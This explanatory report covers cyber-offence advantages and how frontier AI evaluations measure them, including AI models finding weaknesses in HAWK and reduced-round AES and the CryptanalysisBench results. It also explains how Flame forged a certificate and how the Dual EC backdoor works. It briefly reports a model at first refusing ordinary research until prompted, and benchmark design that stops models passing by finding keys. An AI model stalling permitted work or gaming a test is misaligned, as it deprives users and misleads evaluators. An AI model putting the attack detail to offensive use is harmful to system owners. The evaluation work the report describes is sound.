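# Cyber-offence capabilities that give attackers an outsized advantage, and how frontier AI evaluations can track them

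## What counts as an outsized advantage in cyber attack

A cyber attack is an attempt to enter, spy on, alter or disable a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers range from hobbyists who run other people's programs to intelligence services with large teams and secret tools. Much of the difference between them is money, staff and practice, but a few advantages matter more. An attacker who can forge the digital signature by which computers recognise trusted software, or who has planted a weakness in a standard that many products follow, can reach systems that patient and well-funded rivals cannot. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* calls such advantages "cyber-strengths". The testing company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, wrote this taxonomy in 2024 to help it judge what AI models can do for an attacker.

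### How an intrusion runs

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written for the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. It calls the sequence a kill chain, a term borrowed from US military targeting doctrine.

An attack starts with reconnaissance: the attacker picks a target and collects names, email addresses and details of the technology in use. Next comes weaponization, in which the attacker combines a remote-control program with a way to make it run, and packs both into something ordinary such as a PDF. Delivery gets the package to the victim. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's response team saw sophisticated attackers use email attachments, websites and USB sticks most often. In the exploitation stage, the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine, either through a software flaw or because someone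 opened the wrong file. Installation gives the attacker a lasting way back in, and command and control connects the machine to an outside server through which a human operator can send instructions. Only then can the attacker pursue the goal of the attack through "actions on objectives": copying files out, corrupting data, shutting a system down, or using the machine to reach others.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, hardware or configuration that lets an outsider make a system do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is the program or input that uses the vulnerability to do this. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch (a corrective update) exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, which attackers can still exploit wherever nobody has installed the patch.

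Zero-days get most of the attention, but attackers use relatively few of them. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Their slightly wider definition includes any flaw attackers used before the public could get a patch, even if the maker already knew about it. Their count also misses any that went undetected. N-days are far more common. Flashpoint, a company that sells threat intelligence, claims they make up over 80% of the exploited vulnerabilities in its database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. Flashpoint also says the time between disclosure and exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025.

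A hardened target is a system with strong, current and well-configured defences. Its owners have installed the patches, so N-days rarely work, and a single zero-day may not be enough either. Several attacks on mobile phones discovered in 2025 combined three or more vulnerabilities to reach one goal. Web browsers, which their makers have spent years hardening, accounted for less than 10% of that year's zero-days. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works, though they suspect that attackers have also become better at hiding. Attackers also avoid hardened targets when they can. State espionage groups have concentrated on routers and security appliances at the edge of company networks, most of which cannot run the monitoring software that would detect an intruder.

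A powerful exploit is not enough on its own for an attack to succeed. Hutchins and colleagues describe three intrusion attempts from one campaign. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery, then inspected the package and found a zero-day exploit they had no protection against. In March, the attackers used the same exploit with new packaging and delivery infrastructure. This got past the earlier defences, but a measure at another stage stopped them. By June, the defenders had protections at nearly every stage. The zero-day was a real advance for the attackers, but they gained nothing from it because they reused other things that the defenders could recognise.

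A single vulnerability can sometimes amount to a complete attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other users' private information straight from web servers. Those servers had to be open to the public, so attackers had little else to get past. The value of an advantage at one stage therefore depends on the obstacles that remain between the attacker and the goal.

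### Irregular's definition

Irregular distinguishes a cyber-strength from a capability and a domain. A capability is the ability to apply cyber knowledge to reach a goal. The current taxonomy, version 1.1 (April 2025), has five top-level capabilities: gathering intelligence, building malicious tools, using tools, staying hidden, and getting in, whether by exploiting software flaws or deceiving people. A domain is the setting in which someone applies a capability, such as mobile phones, industrial control systems or the supply chain that delivers software to users. Reconnaissance is one capability, but studying a company from outside is different work from exploring its network after gaining a foothold.

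A cyber-strength is a skill, an area of knowledge or a form of access that gives its holder what Irregular calls a "unique and significant" advantage. Irregular writes that a strength "usually" lets an actor carry out far more attacks (the scale test), reach targets that would otherwise stay protected (the hardened-target test), or both. The tests are therefore signs of a strength rather than strict conditions, and the definition depends mainly on the vaguer words "unique and significant".

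The taxonomy has four examples and makes no claim to be complete:

- Cryptographic capabilities, such as signing code so that other machines trust it, or breaking common encryption methods such as AES and RSA.
- Backdoors in protocols, for instance a hidden weakness in a widely used standard from NIST, the US standards agency.
- Access to the data or code of key companies. Microsoft's internal documentation of Windows, for example, could greatly shorten the work of developing an exploit.
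- Novel TEMPEST capabilities, meaning new physical ways to extract information from equipment. The best-known older technique is Van Eck phreaking, which reconstructs the picture on a screen from the signals the screen gives off.

These examples meet the two tests to different degrees. A backdoor in a common standard passes both, because it can expose every product that follows the standard, including well-defended ones. Reading a screen's emissions might defeat a computer with no network connection, but it requires equipment close to the screen, so it does little to increase the number of targets. The examples also differ in how far an AI model can be tested for them. An evaluation of a model's skill might show that it can break a weak cipher, but it would not reveal who holds Microsoft's documents.

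Irregular deliberately excludes several capabilities. It accepts that general coding ability probably correlates with hacking skill, but argues that there is no clear boundary (the same logic could justify testing a model's English), that many cyber tasks already require the model to write code, and that the industry tests coding enough. It omits planning and orchestration because they are not specific to cyber security. It also omits hiring people and buying goods on criminal markets, which it considers a matter for other kinds of evaluation.

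These choices are reasonable for a taxonomy of skills but more awkward for a list of outsized advantages. An AI system that could plan and run ordinary intrusions without supervision might multiply the number of attacks its owner can carry out, which is what the scale test measures, but the taxonomy excludes the ability that would make this possible. Irregular concedes part of this, writing that several threat scenarios depend on planning, that weak planning commonly holds AI systems back, and that it watches for this in its own evaluations.

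Irregular also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its business is testing models and building scoring frameworks (SecurityWeek, *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*). Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to examine how people might misuse their models. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions $80 million in funding and notes that OpenAI cites its evaluations in the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. A firm that sells tests has some reason to present danger as something tests can measure, though Irregular also sees more of these models than most outsiders do. The taxonomy offers no data on how much any of the four examples has helped an attacker, so they rest on the company's professional judgement.

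### An older ranking of attackers

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorts attackers by capability into six tiers, grouped in three pairs. Attackers in Tiers I and II use known vulnerabilities; Tier I attackers run code that others wrote, while Tier II attackers can make some of their own tools. Attackers in Tiers III and IV can find new vulnerabilities. States in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and years of work to create vulnerabilities in systems that were otherwise well protected. They might tamper with a product during design, manufacture or shipping, or send spies to bribe and blackmail. The Board put only a few countries in the top pair, and named the United States, China and Russia.

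A Soviet operation during the Cold War shows what it means to create a vulnerability. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet technicians had replaced a support bar in each with an identical-looking one that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. IBM's original typewriters did not have this flaw, so studying one could not have revealed it. The Board thought the Americans were unlikely to have discovered the altered bars without a tip from a friendly intelligence service.

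Both of Irregular's tests have a counterpart in this ranking. Each step from one pair to the next lets attackers reach better-protected targets. Within each of the upper two pairs, the tiers differ mainly in scale. Tier IV has bigger and better-organised teams than Tier III, and a Tier VI state has the people, money and equipment to run many elaborate operations at once. The Board acknowledged that Tier VI methods could get into almost any target given enough time, but they are so expensive that even the strongest attacker has to choose its targets. Attacker scarcity, the assumption that few people can run sophisticated attacks and so few targets face them, depends on that expense.

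The tiers are hard to apply to real attackers because an advanced state uses the crudest method that will work, partly to keep its better ones secret, so its behaviour on a given day may look like Tier II. Crude methods often work, and even important targets are not always hardened against them. The Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon's own red teams, which play the attacker in exercises, could defeat military systems with tools downloaded from the internet. The disruption was typically so great that the exercise had to be restarted without the cyber attack.

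Attackers can also acquire capabilities they could not develop themselves. The Board noted that states sometimes pass higher-tier capabilities to criminal groups that act for them. The market in zero-days has since spread such capabilities more widely. Charrier and colleagues write that the best-resourced groups once kept zero-day exploits to themselves. In 2025, for the first time in their records, the researchers attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. A vendor's customer can exploit a newly found vulnerability without being able to find one. Irregular leaves purchases out of its taxonomy, which makes sense for measuring a model's own skill, but in practice money can replace a good deal of skill.

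### Advantage over whom?

A ranking of attackers compares them with each other but does not show how attackers as a whole compare with defenders. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed the literature on that question and collected nine arguments on each side. The arguments in each row below are not matched pairs.

| Why defenders might have the advantage | Why attackers might have the advantage |
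|---|---|
| They design the digital terrain | They need only one success |
| They can limit damage and recover | They choose whom to strike |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can bring in as much computing power as they can afford | They choose their goal |
| Attackers must get through every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep systems running |
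| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | The same weakness recurs in many products |
| Attacking is illegitimate | Many systems depend on one component |

Within a single campaign, an attacker has to defeat or bypass every defence in the way, but the attacker can mount many campaigns and needs only one to succeed. Hutchins and colleagues look mainly at single campaigns, and conclude that determined attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders", since a single protective measure breaks the chain and defenders learn from each repeated attempt. That holds best when the defenders have skilled analysts and the attackers keep returning to the same target, and less well for a small firm that meets an attacker once.

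On the second level, attackers gain from scale. If an attacker makes ten times as many attempts, the defenders must cut the success rate of each attempt to a tenth to keep the number of break-ins the same. Lohn gives an example in which a strong defensive AI finds and closes a million possible ways in, while a weaker offensive AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has an opening. If each of the attacker's finds has a 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list, independently of the rest, the attacker will still have at least one open route about 63% of the time. This result depends on the two sides searching differently, because the attacker gets nothing if the defender finds everything the attacker does. A real campaign may also need several openings in a row, and every failed attempt risks revealing the attacker's methods.

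So a capability can give an attacker an advantage over other attackers without giving it one over defenders, or the reverse. If only one group has a tool that finds unknown vulnerabilities, that group is far ahead of its rivals, but it may strike rarely for fear that defenders will spot the method and fix the vulnerability. Once everyone has the tool, it no longer puts any attacker ahead of the others, and defenders can run it on their own code with as much computing power as they can pay for. Lohn expects that wide access to expert AI would narrow the gap between the weakest and the strongest attackers, and argues that the danger would then depend on whether defences improve faster than attackers do. If the tools mostly exploit known flaws, better defences at small organisations might cancel much of the attackers' gain. If they find new flaws, defenders could struggle, because getting everybody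 to install a patch has usually taken longer than writing it.

This is hard to reconcile with the word "unique" in Irregular's definition, because a skill that every attacker has is not unique to anyone. Such a skill could still do more damage when thousands of criminals have it than when only one cautious intelligence service did. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and does not name an overall winner. The question may not have one answer, since "advantage" in this literature can refer to money, damage, coercion or difficulty. Lohn reports that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of up to a million.

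### Where a capability becomes a strength

Under Irregular's definition, a strength must raise the number of attacks "considerably", but Irregular does not specify whether that means twice as many or a hundred times as many, or compared with whom. Ten more break-ins a year would double the total for a gang that manages ten, but would barely change it for a large intelligence service. "Hardened" has no definition either. Lohn has in mind something like a big company with a full team of security experts, whereas the Defense Science Board worried about nuclear command systems. A model that could break into the company might still fail against those systems. Irregular separately scores the difficulty of tasks with a scheme called SOLVE+, but a task can be very difficult without giving much of an advantage to whoever completes it.

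The baseline also changes over time. According to Flashpoint's figures, an attacker who could exploit a newly published flaw within six weeks was much faster than most attackers in 2020 but about average by 2025.

The Defense Science Board estimated roughly how much an attacker would need to invest to operate at each tier. This is a sensible measure as long as skill and cost rise together. By 2013 they no longer did at the bottom of the ranking, where attack toolkits that sold for between $40 and $4,000 let almost anyone exploit a known, unpatched flaw. If an AI model made it possible to discover new flaws for a similar price, spending would no longer separate Tier II from Tier III. An evaluator would still have to decide how large a fall in price, or how many extra victims, is enough to call the model's skill a cyber-strength.

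## Breaking cryptography, from Flame to Claude Mythos Preview

Most defences on a computer network rely on cryptography at some point. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data, and digital signatures let a computer check where a program or message came from. An attacker who can defeat either one may not need a flaw in the target's software, because the target will accept the attacker's program even when its software works as intended. Irregular's first example of a cyber-strength covers both kinds of attack. The best-known public case of a forged signature is Flame, an espionage program that became public in May 2012 after infecting computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East.

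### Flame's forged certificate

Flame spread partly through Windows Update, the service that delivers Microsoft's patches. An infected computer posed as a source of updates to other computers on the same local network and offered them a copy of Flame. The copy carried a signature that Windows accepted as Microsoft's.

A digital signature is meant to prove that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and has not been changed since. To sign a program, its maker runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and then applies the secret key to the fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain organisation and may be used for certain purposes, such as signing software.

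The weakness is that the signature covers only the fingerprint. If two files have the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid on the other. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, so a hash function is secure only if nobody can find them. MD5, the function in this case, produces 128-bit fingerprints. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^64 attempts rather than 2^128, because every new file can match any of the earlier ones. Researchers published a much faster method in 2004 and a more dangerous kind of collision, the chosen-prefix collision, in 2007. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two different texts and adds calculated filler to each until the fingerprints match. A forger can use this to prepare a harmless certificate that an authority will sign and a harmful one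 for which the same signature is valid.

Microsoft's licensing service for business customers still signed certificates with MD5. Flame's makers obtained an ordinary certificate from the service and used an MD5 collision to transfer its signature to a certificate they had forged. They didn't need the collision on Windows XP, because a separate mistake by Microsoft let the ordinary licensing certificates sign software. Windows Vista and later versions rejected those certificates, so the attackers needed the collision there.

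Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI who had helped develop the public chosen-prefix method, analysed the forged certificate. He found traces of a chosen-prefix attack that did not match any published one, so Flame's makers had cryptanalysts (specialists in breaking ciphers) who had developed their own variant. Their mathematical skill was harder to obtain than the computing power, which need not have been expensive. In 2008 Stevens and others had forged a certificate with a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, although Flame's makers also had to predict details that Microsoft's service would write into the certificate, which probably took repeated attempts.

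Flame clearly met the hardened-target test, because it attacked through the patching system and so exposed even careful owners who installed every patch. It is a weaker example of an attack that scales. One forged certificate could deceive any number of Windows computers, but the attackers first needed a foothold on the victim's local network, and the security company Kaspersky Lab estimated only about a thousand infections. The advantage was also short-lived once the attack became public, because Microsoft revoked the certificates within about a week. An attacker can gain much the same power without breaking any cryptography by stealing a genuine signing key.

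### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

Flame's makers exploited a hash function that cryptographers had distrusted for years. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new weaknesses in algorithms that experts still considered sound. The model had already found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the new weaknesses, which are in the mathematics of the algorithms themselves.

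The more important of the two is an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes in use today if anyone builds a large enough one. NIST asked for additional schemes of this kind in 2022. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two descriptions of a lattice can look unrelated even when one is only a rotated version of the other, and HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to work out the rotation in high dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice (a nontrivial automorphism), which is a way to move the whole grid so that it lands exactly on itself, as a square does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could use such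 a symmetry if they could find it efficiently, but had not established whether that was possible for HAWK. Knowing the symmetry leaves an attacker with far fewer possibilities to search.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering the secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic describes the effect as halving the effective key size, though the drop for HAWK-256 is a little smaller, since halving the exponent would give 2^32. The work still grows exponentially with key size, so larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. The designers could have restored the intended security by doubling the key size, but that would have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Keyfactor, which sells certificate-management software, reports that HAWK's team withdrew it from the standardisation process.

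The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy considered the key idea but dropped it as infeasible. A second copy found how to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas or which software library to use for checking.

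### Seven rounds of AES

The second result concerns AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted data. AES scrambles its input by repeating an operation called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Nobody has a practical attack on all ten, so researchers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Anthropic's attack is on a seven-round version.

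The attack assumes that the attacker can choose messages, have them encrypted under the unknown key, and see the results. In the best earlier attacks of this type, called "meet-in-the-middle" attacks, the attacker calculates a large table in advance, works inward from the observed data, and looks for a match between the two. In one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 values for an unknown quantity and look each one up in the table. The model devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker can skip the guess. The new fingerprint takes longer to calculate, which reduces the gain, but the model found other savings. Overall, the attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures running time.

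The attack is still far from practical because it requires about 2^89 cipher operations and 2^105 chosen messages. A machine that encrypted a trillion messages a second would need over a trillion years to produce that many.

Anthropic published the prompts, and they contain no cryptographic advice. A researcher built a system that let the model propose hypotheses and test them with experiments. At first the model would not seriously try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing work on AES. The researcher replied that models tended to assume this and needed a lot of prompting. The researcher then set seven-round AES as the goal and sent three more substantive messages, all telling the model to keep to that target and look for hard, publishable results. The model produced the central idea three days later, and the whole process took about a week and used about a billion tokens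 (fragments of words) of output.

Checking the result took longer than finding it. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The $100,000 does not include their time or salaries.

### How good were the results?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both attacks on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considers the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He also notes that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. Its ingredients were well known, but no one had applied them thoroughly. He sees this as exactly the sort of work AI does well, which suggests that other schemes may have similar weaknesses that no one has had time to look for.

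Green considers the AES result a small increment on work from 2013. He is also unsure how real the speed-up is, since nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 operations and the gain is therefore only theoretical. This is a fair objection to the headline figure, but a weaker one to the claim that the model had a new idea.

Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes. Designers can make symmetric ciphers messy, so that they have no structure for an attacker to use. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem with a shortcut for the key's owner, and only a handful of suitable problems are known. Green thinks too few people have studied even the older ones, such as the problem behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

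He also warns that models produce many results that look real but are wrong, which has made verification the bottleneck in research. Anyone can check the HAWK attack in a few hours by running its code against the weakened challenge version and seeing whether it recovers the key, but experts have to read the AES attack line by line. The bottleneck gives less protection than it might seem to, because attackers only care about attacks that run, and those are easy to check.

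Anthropic also reports that the model found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs on a desktop computer. Anthropic has not finished studying this attack, which does not affect the full cipher. The model also broke 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent, and made gains of less than tenfold against several other algorithms.

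All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. The code for the HAWK attack is public, so others can check the attack themselves. Anthropic's claim that humans contributed little is harder to check, although the published prompts support it for AES.

### Measuring the skill with CryptanalysisBench

Two discoveries do not show how often a model succeeds, or whether other models could do the same. CryptanalysisBench provides more evidence on both. Anthropic developed this benchmark jointly with researchers from three universities: TU Berlin, ETH Zurich and Tel Aviv. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces its summary. The benchmark has 191 tasks covering six families of cryptographic algorithm, most of them taken from four NIST competitions, and sorts them into three tiers.

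| Tier | What the model must attack | Reported results for five models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schemes with a known practical break | 65% to 86% broken |
| 2 | Schemes with no known practical break, at full strength and in scaled-down versions | 6 to 12 broken at full strength; 24 to 61 across the scaled-down versions |
| 3 | Algorithms in real use, at the limits of current research | No figures in the summary |

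The five models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It scored at least 65% in Tier 1, since that was the lowest score. Attackers can therefore already use a model with this level of skill, and no AI company can cut off their access.

The benchmark keeps the secret key in a program separate from the model's workspace. The model can send queries to that program and receive answers, as a real attacker might, but it cannot pass by finding the key in a file or in memory.

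Some tasks ask the model to tell a cipher's output from random data. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so the benchmark requires at least 17 correct answers in 20 trials. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses, 1,351 meet that threshold, so a guesser passes about 0.13% of the time. If all 191 tasks were of this type and five models guessed their way through each task once, about one of the 955 attempts would pass by chance, on average.

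The rule is stricter about weak attacks than academic cryptographers usually are. Researchers would often count a method that gives the right answer 70% of the time as a discovery, but a model using it would reach 17 wins in only about 11% of its attempts, unless it could improve its odds by combining many queries within each trial. The stricter rule makes sense for judging danger because an attacker needs a method that works reliably.

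Memorisation is a more serious problem. Tier 1 consists of schemes whose weaknesses are already public, so a model may have read the solution during training. A high score there shows that the model can turn a published attack into working code, which is useful to an attacker, but not that it can find a new attack. Scaled-down versions help somewhat, because a model cannot recite an attack on a version nobody has written about, though it may still adapt a known technique. The best evidence of discovery is a previously unpublished result. The benchmark's makers report two that they believe to be new: a way to recover the key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

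Irregular's Spell Bound task is a narrower test in which the model must forge a digital signature. This is close to what Flame's makers did, and it is easy to score because the signature either passes the check or does not. But the task tests only one way to achieve one goal. If its author knows that it can be solved, then someone has already found the weakness, and success would not show that the model could find an unknown weakness in a widely used scheme.

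### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, based on work with unreleased Claude models. They concern the mathematics behind two finished NIST standards, rather than a candidate like HAWK. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Both are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and organisations have begun to adopt them.

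One of the papers presents a quantum algorithm for some of the problems the two standards rely on. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the method is faster than earlier ones only at sizes far beyond those in use, and that for real keys it is "still dramatically slower than the methods that already exist". Anthropic tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat to widely used systems. Even so, the company wrote that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the schemes efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that pattern.

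Theorists compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so an algorithm that is faster in theory can be slower at the sizes used in practice. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the new attack is far slower, because it needs 2^1000 steps and the old one needs 2^256. By n = 16,384 it is far faster, with 2^2744 steps compared with 2^4096. The new formula is an example of quasi-polynomial growth, the kind Anthropic claims for its algorithm.

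Twenty-one independent cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to respond to the news, and several of them had received the results on 16 November. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) called the scale of the attack on the NIST standards "galactic". The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice scheme.

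The group nevertheless thinks improvements to the attack are likely in the near future, and it regards it as an open question whether they will reduce the resources needed to break the actual standards. It recommended that organisations continue to adopt the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It considers delay the greater risk because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

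### The RSA rumour and the government warning

Before the papers appeared, many people expected something much worse. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* describes how rumours spread over the Thanksgiving weekend that Anthropic's AI had broken a major encryption algorithm. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard from several people that a leading AI company had cracked 2048-bit RSA, which protects bank accounts and password stores. RSA depends on how hard it is to recover two large primes from their product. No one has produced evidence of such a break, and the lattice papers concern different mathematics.

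A real paper may have added to the confusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, researchers reported on 23 November that AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. This might bring forward the date when a quantum computer could break RSA, but the attack still needs one.

Some cryptographers criticised how Anthropic handled the news. The Block reports that Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, called the research very significant but asked why outsiders like him had to reassure people that cryptocurrencies were safe. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, also criticises commentators who speculated before the papers were out.

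Two days after the release, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice work, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The warning is harder to assess because the official would not name the companies and the government has not named the algorithms.

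The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance lists several methods to remove, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use, but does not describe any of them as broken. The guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. The RSA advice would be strange if the NSA believed AI had broken RSA altogether, but it does not rule out a smaller advance against shorter keys.

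People who know more have given only hints. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both accounts can be right, since a discovery may weaken an algorithm by a worrying amount and still leave it impractical to break.

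OpenAI appears to have taken seriously the possibility of a real break. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* says the restriction came with a warning that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the instruction.

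One argument for such a rule is that a working method for breaking a common algorithm would itself be a cyber-strength, and anyone who stole it from the company would have it too. But the rule would not stop other developers, or users of open-weight models, from finding the same method. OpenAI would also know less about what its own models can do, and defenders would get less warning.

### What would pass the two tests

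None of the published results from 2026 gives an attacker a practical way into a system that people use. HAWK was only a candidate, the AES attack does not break the full cipher, and the lattice attack needs an enormous quantum computer. These results are evidence of a growing skill, not of a cyber-strength in use. The discoveries behind the NSA's warning might be different, since they concern algorithms in current use, but outsiders cannot apply either test to them without knowing what an attack would require.

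A practical attack on 2048-bit RSA that ran on existing computers would pass the hardened-target test, because good configuration and prompt patching do not help if RSA itself is broken. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of the review group, told Metz that such an attack would be "very, very serious".

Whether it also passed the scale test would depend on how much it costs to break each key and on what that key protects. If breaking one key cost a million dollars, an attacker could not afford to read ordinary people's traffic one connection at a time. But an attacker who spent the same million on a key that signs software updates could reach every computer that trusts the signature. Breaking an encryption key can also expose messages recorded earlier. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later,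 and no upgrade can protect a message that an attacker has already recorded.

A public break would lose value as organisations replaced the algorithm, but that would take years. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, under current US deadlines, federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and most other systems by 2035. Flame shows how long some systems can keep using a broken algorithm. Microsoft's licensing service was still using MD5 more than three years after researchers publicly forged a certificate with it in 2008.

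CryptanalysisBench's third tier tests for a working attack on a deployed algorithm at its real key size. This would be the most informative result for an evaluator, but by the time a model passes, the break already exists. For earlier warning, evaluators have to follow the trend in attacks on weaker versions, measured by how many rounds of a cipher models can break, how large a key they can recover, and how much the attacks cost. Anthropic's figure of $100,000 for each of its two main results is a useful starting point. It is far less than the billions that the Defense Science Board associated with the most capable states, and many criminal groups could afford it.

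## Backdoored standards and eavesdropping on hardware

An attacker who helps to write a cryptographic standard may never need to break it, because they can build in a backdoor, a hidden way around the protection it offers. Irregular counts such backdoors as a cyber-strength, along with new ways of reading the signals that hardware gives off. AI evaluations barely test for either. The best-documented backdoored standard is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST adopted in 2006.

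### Two points and a secret number

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot guess. A computer collects a little randomness from unpredictable physical events inside it, and a pseudorandom number generator uses that randomness to produce many more numbers. The generator keeps an internal state, a number that it updates at every step and uses to calculate its output. The procedure is public, so anyone who learns the state can calculate everything the generator will produce next. Some outputs become secret keys, and others become nonces, which are single-use numbers that the computer sends openly when it sets up a connection. If the generator is sound, seeing the nonce does not help an eavesdropper guess the key.

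Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the original point and the result. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by its state to get the output, and multiplies P by the same state to get the next state. The backdoor is the relation P = dQ, where d is a secret number. Anyone who knows d can multiply an output by it to get the next state.

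Ordinary numbers show why this works. Suppose Q is 5 and d is 7, so P is 35. If the state is 4, the output is 4 × 5 = 20 and the next state is 4 × 35 = 140. An eavesdropper who sees the 20 and knows d can calculate the next state, 7 × 20 = 140, without knowing the 4. Here anyone could find d by dividing 35 by 5, but on an elliptic curve only the person who chose the points to fit d would know it. The real generator also drops 2 of the 32 bytes in each result, so the eavesdropper has about 65,000 possibilities to try, which a computer can do quickly.

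Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described this attack publicly in August 2007. They showed that whoever generated the points might hold d, but could not show that anyone did. Such a backdoor is attractive to an intelligence service because rivals who study the same standard still can't use the backdoor without d.

### How Dual EC became a standard

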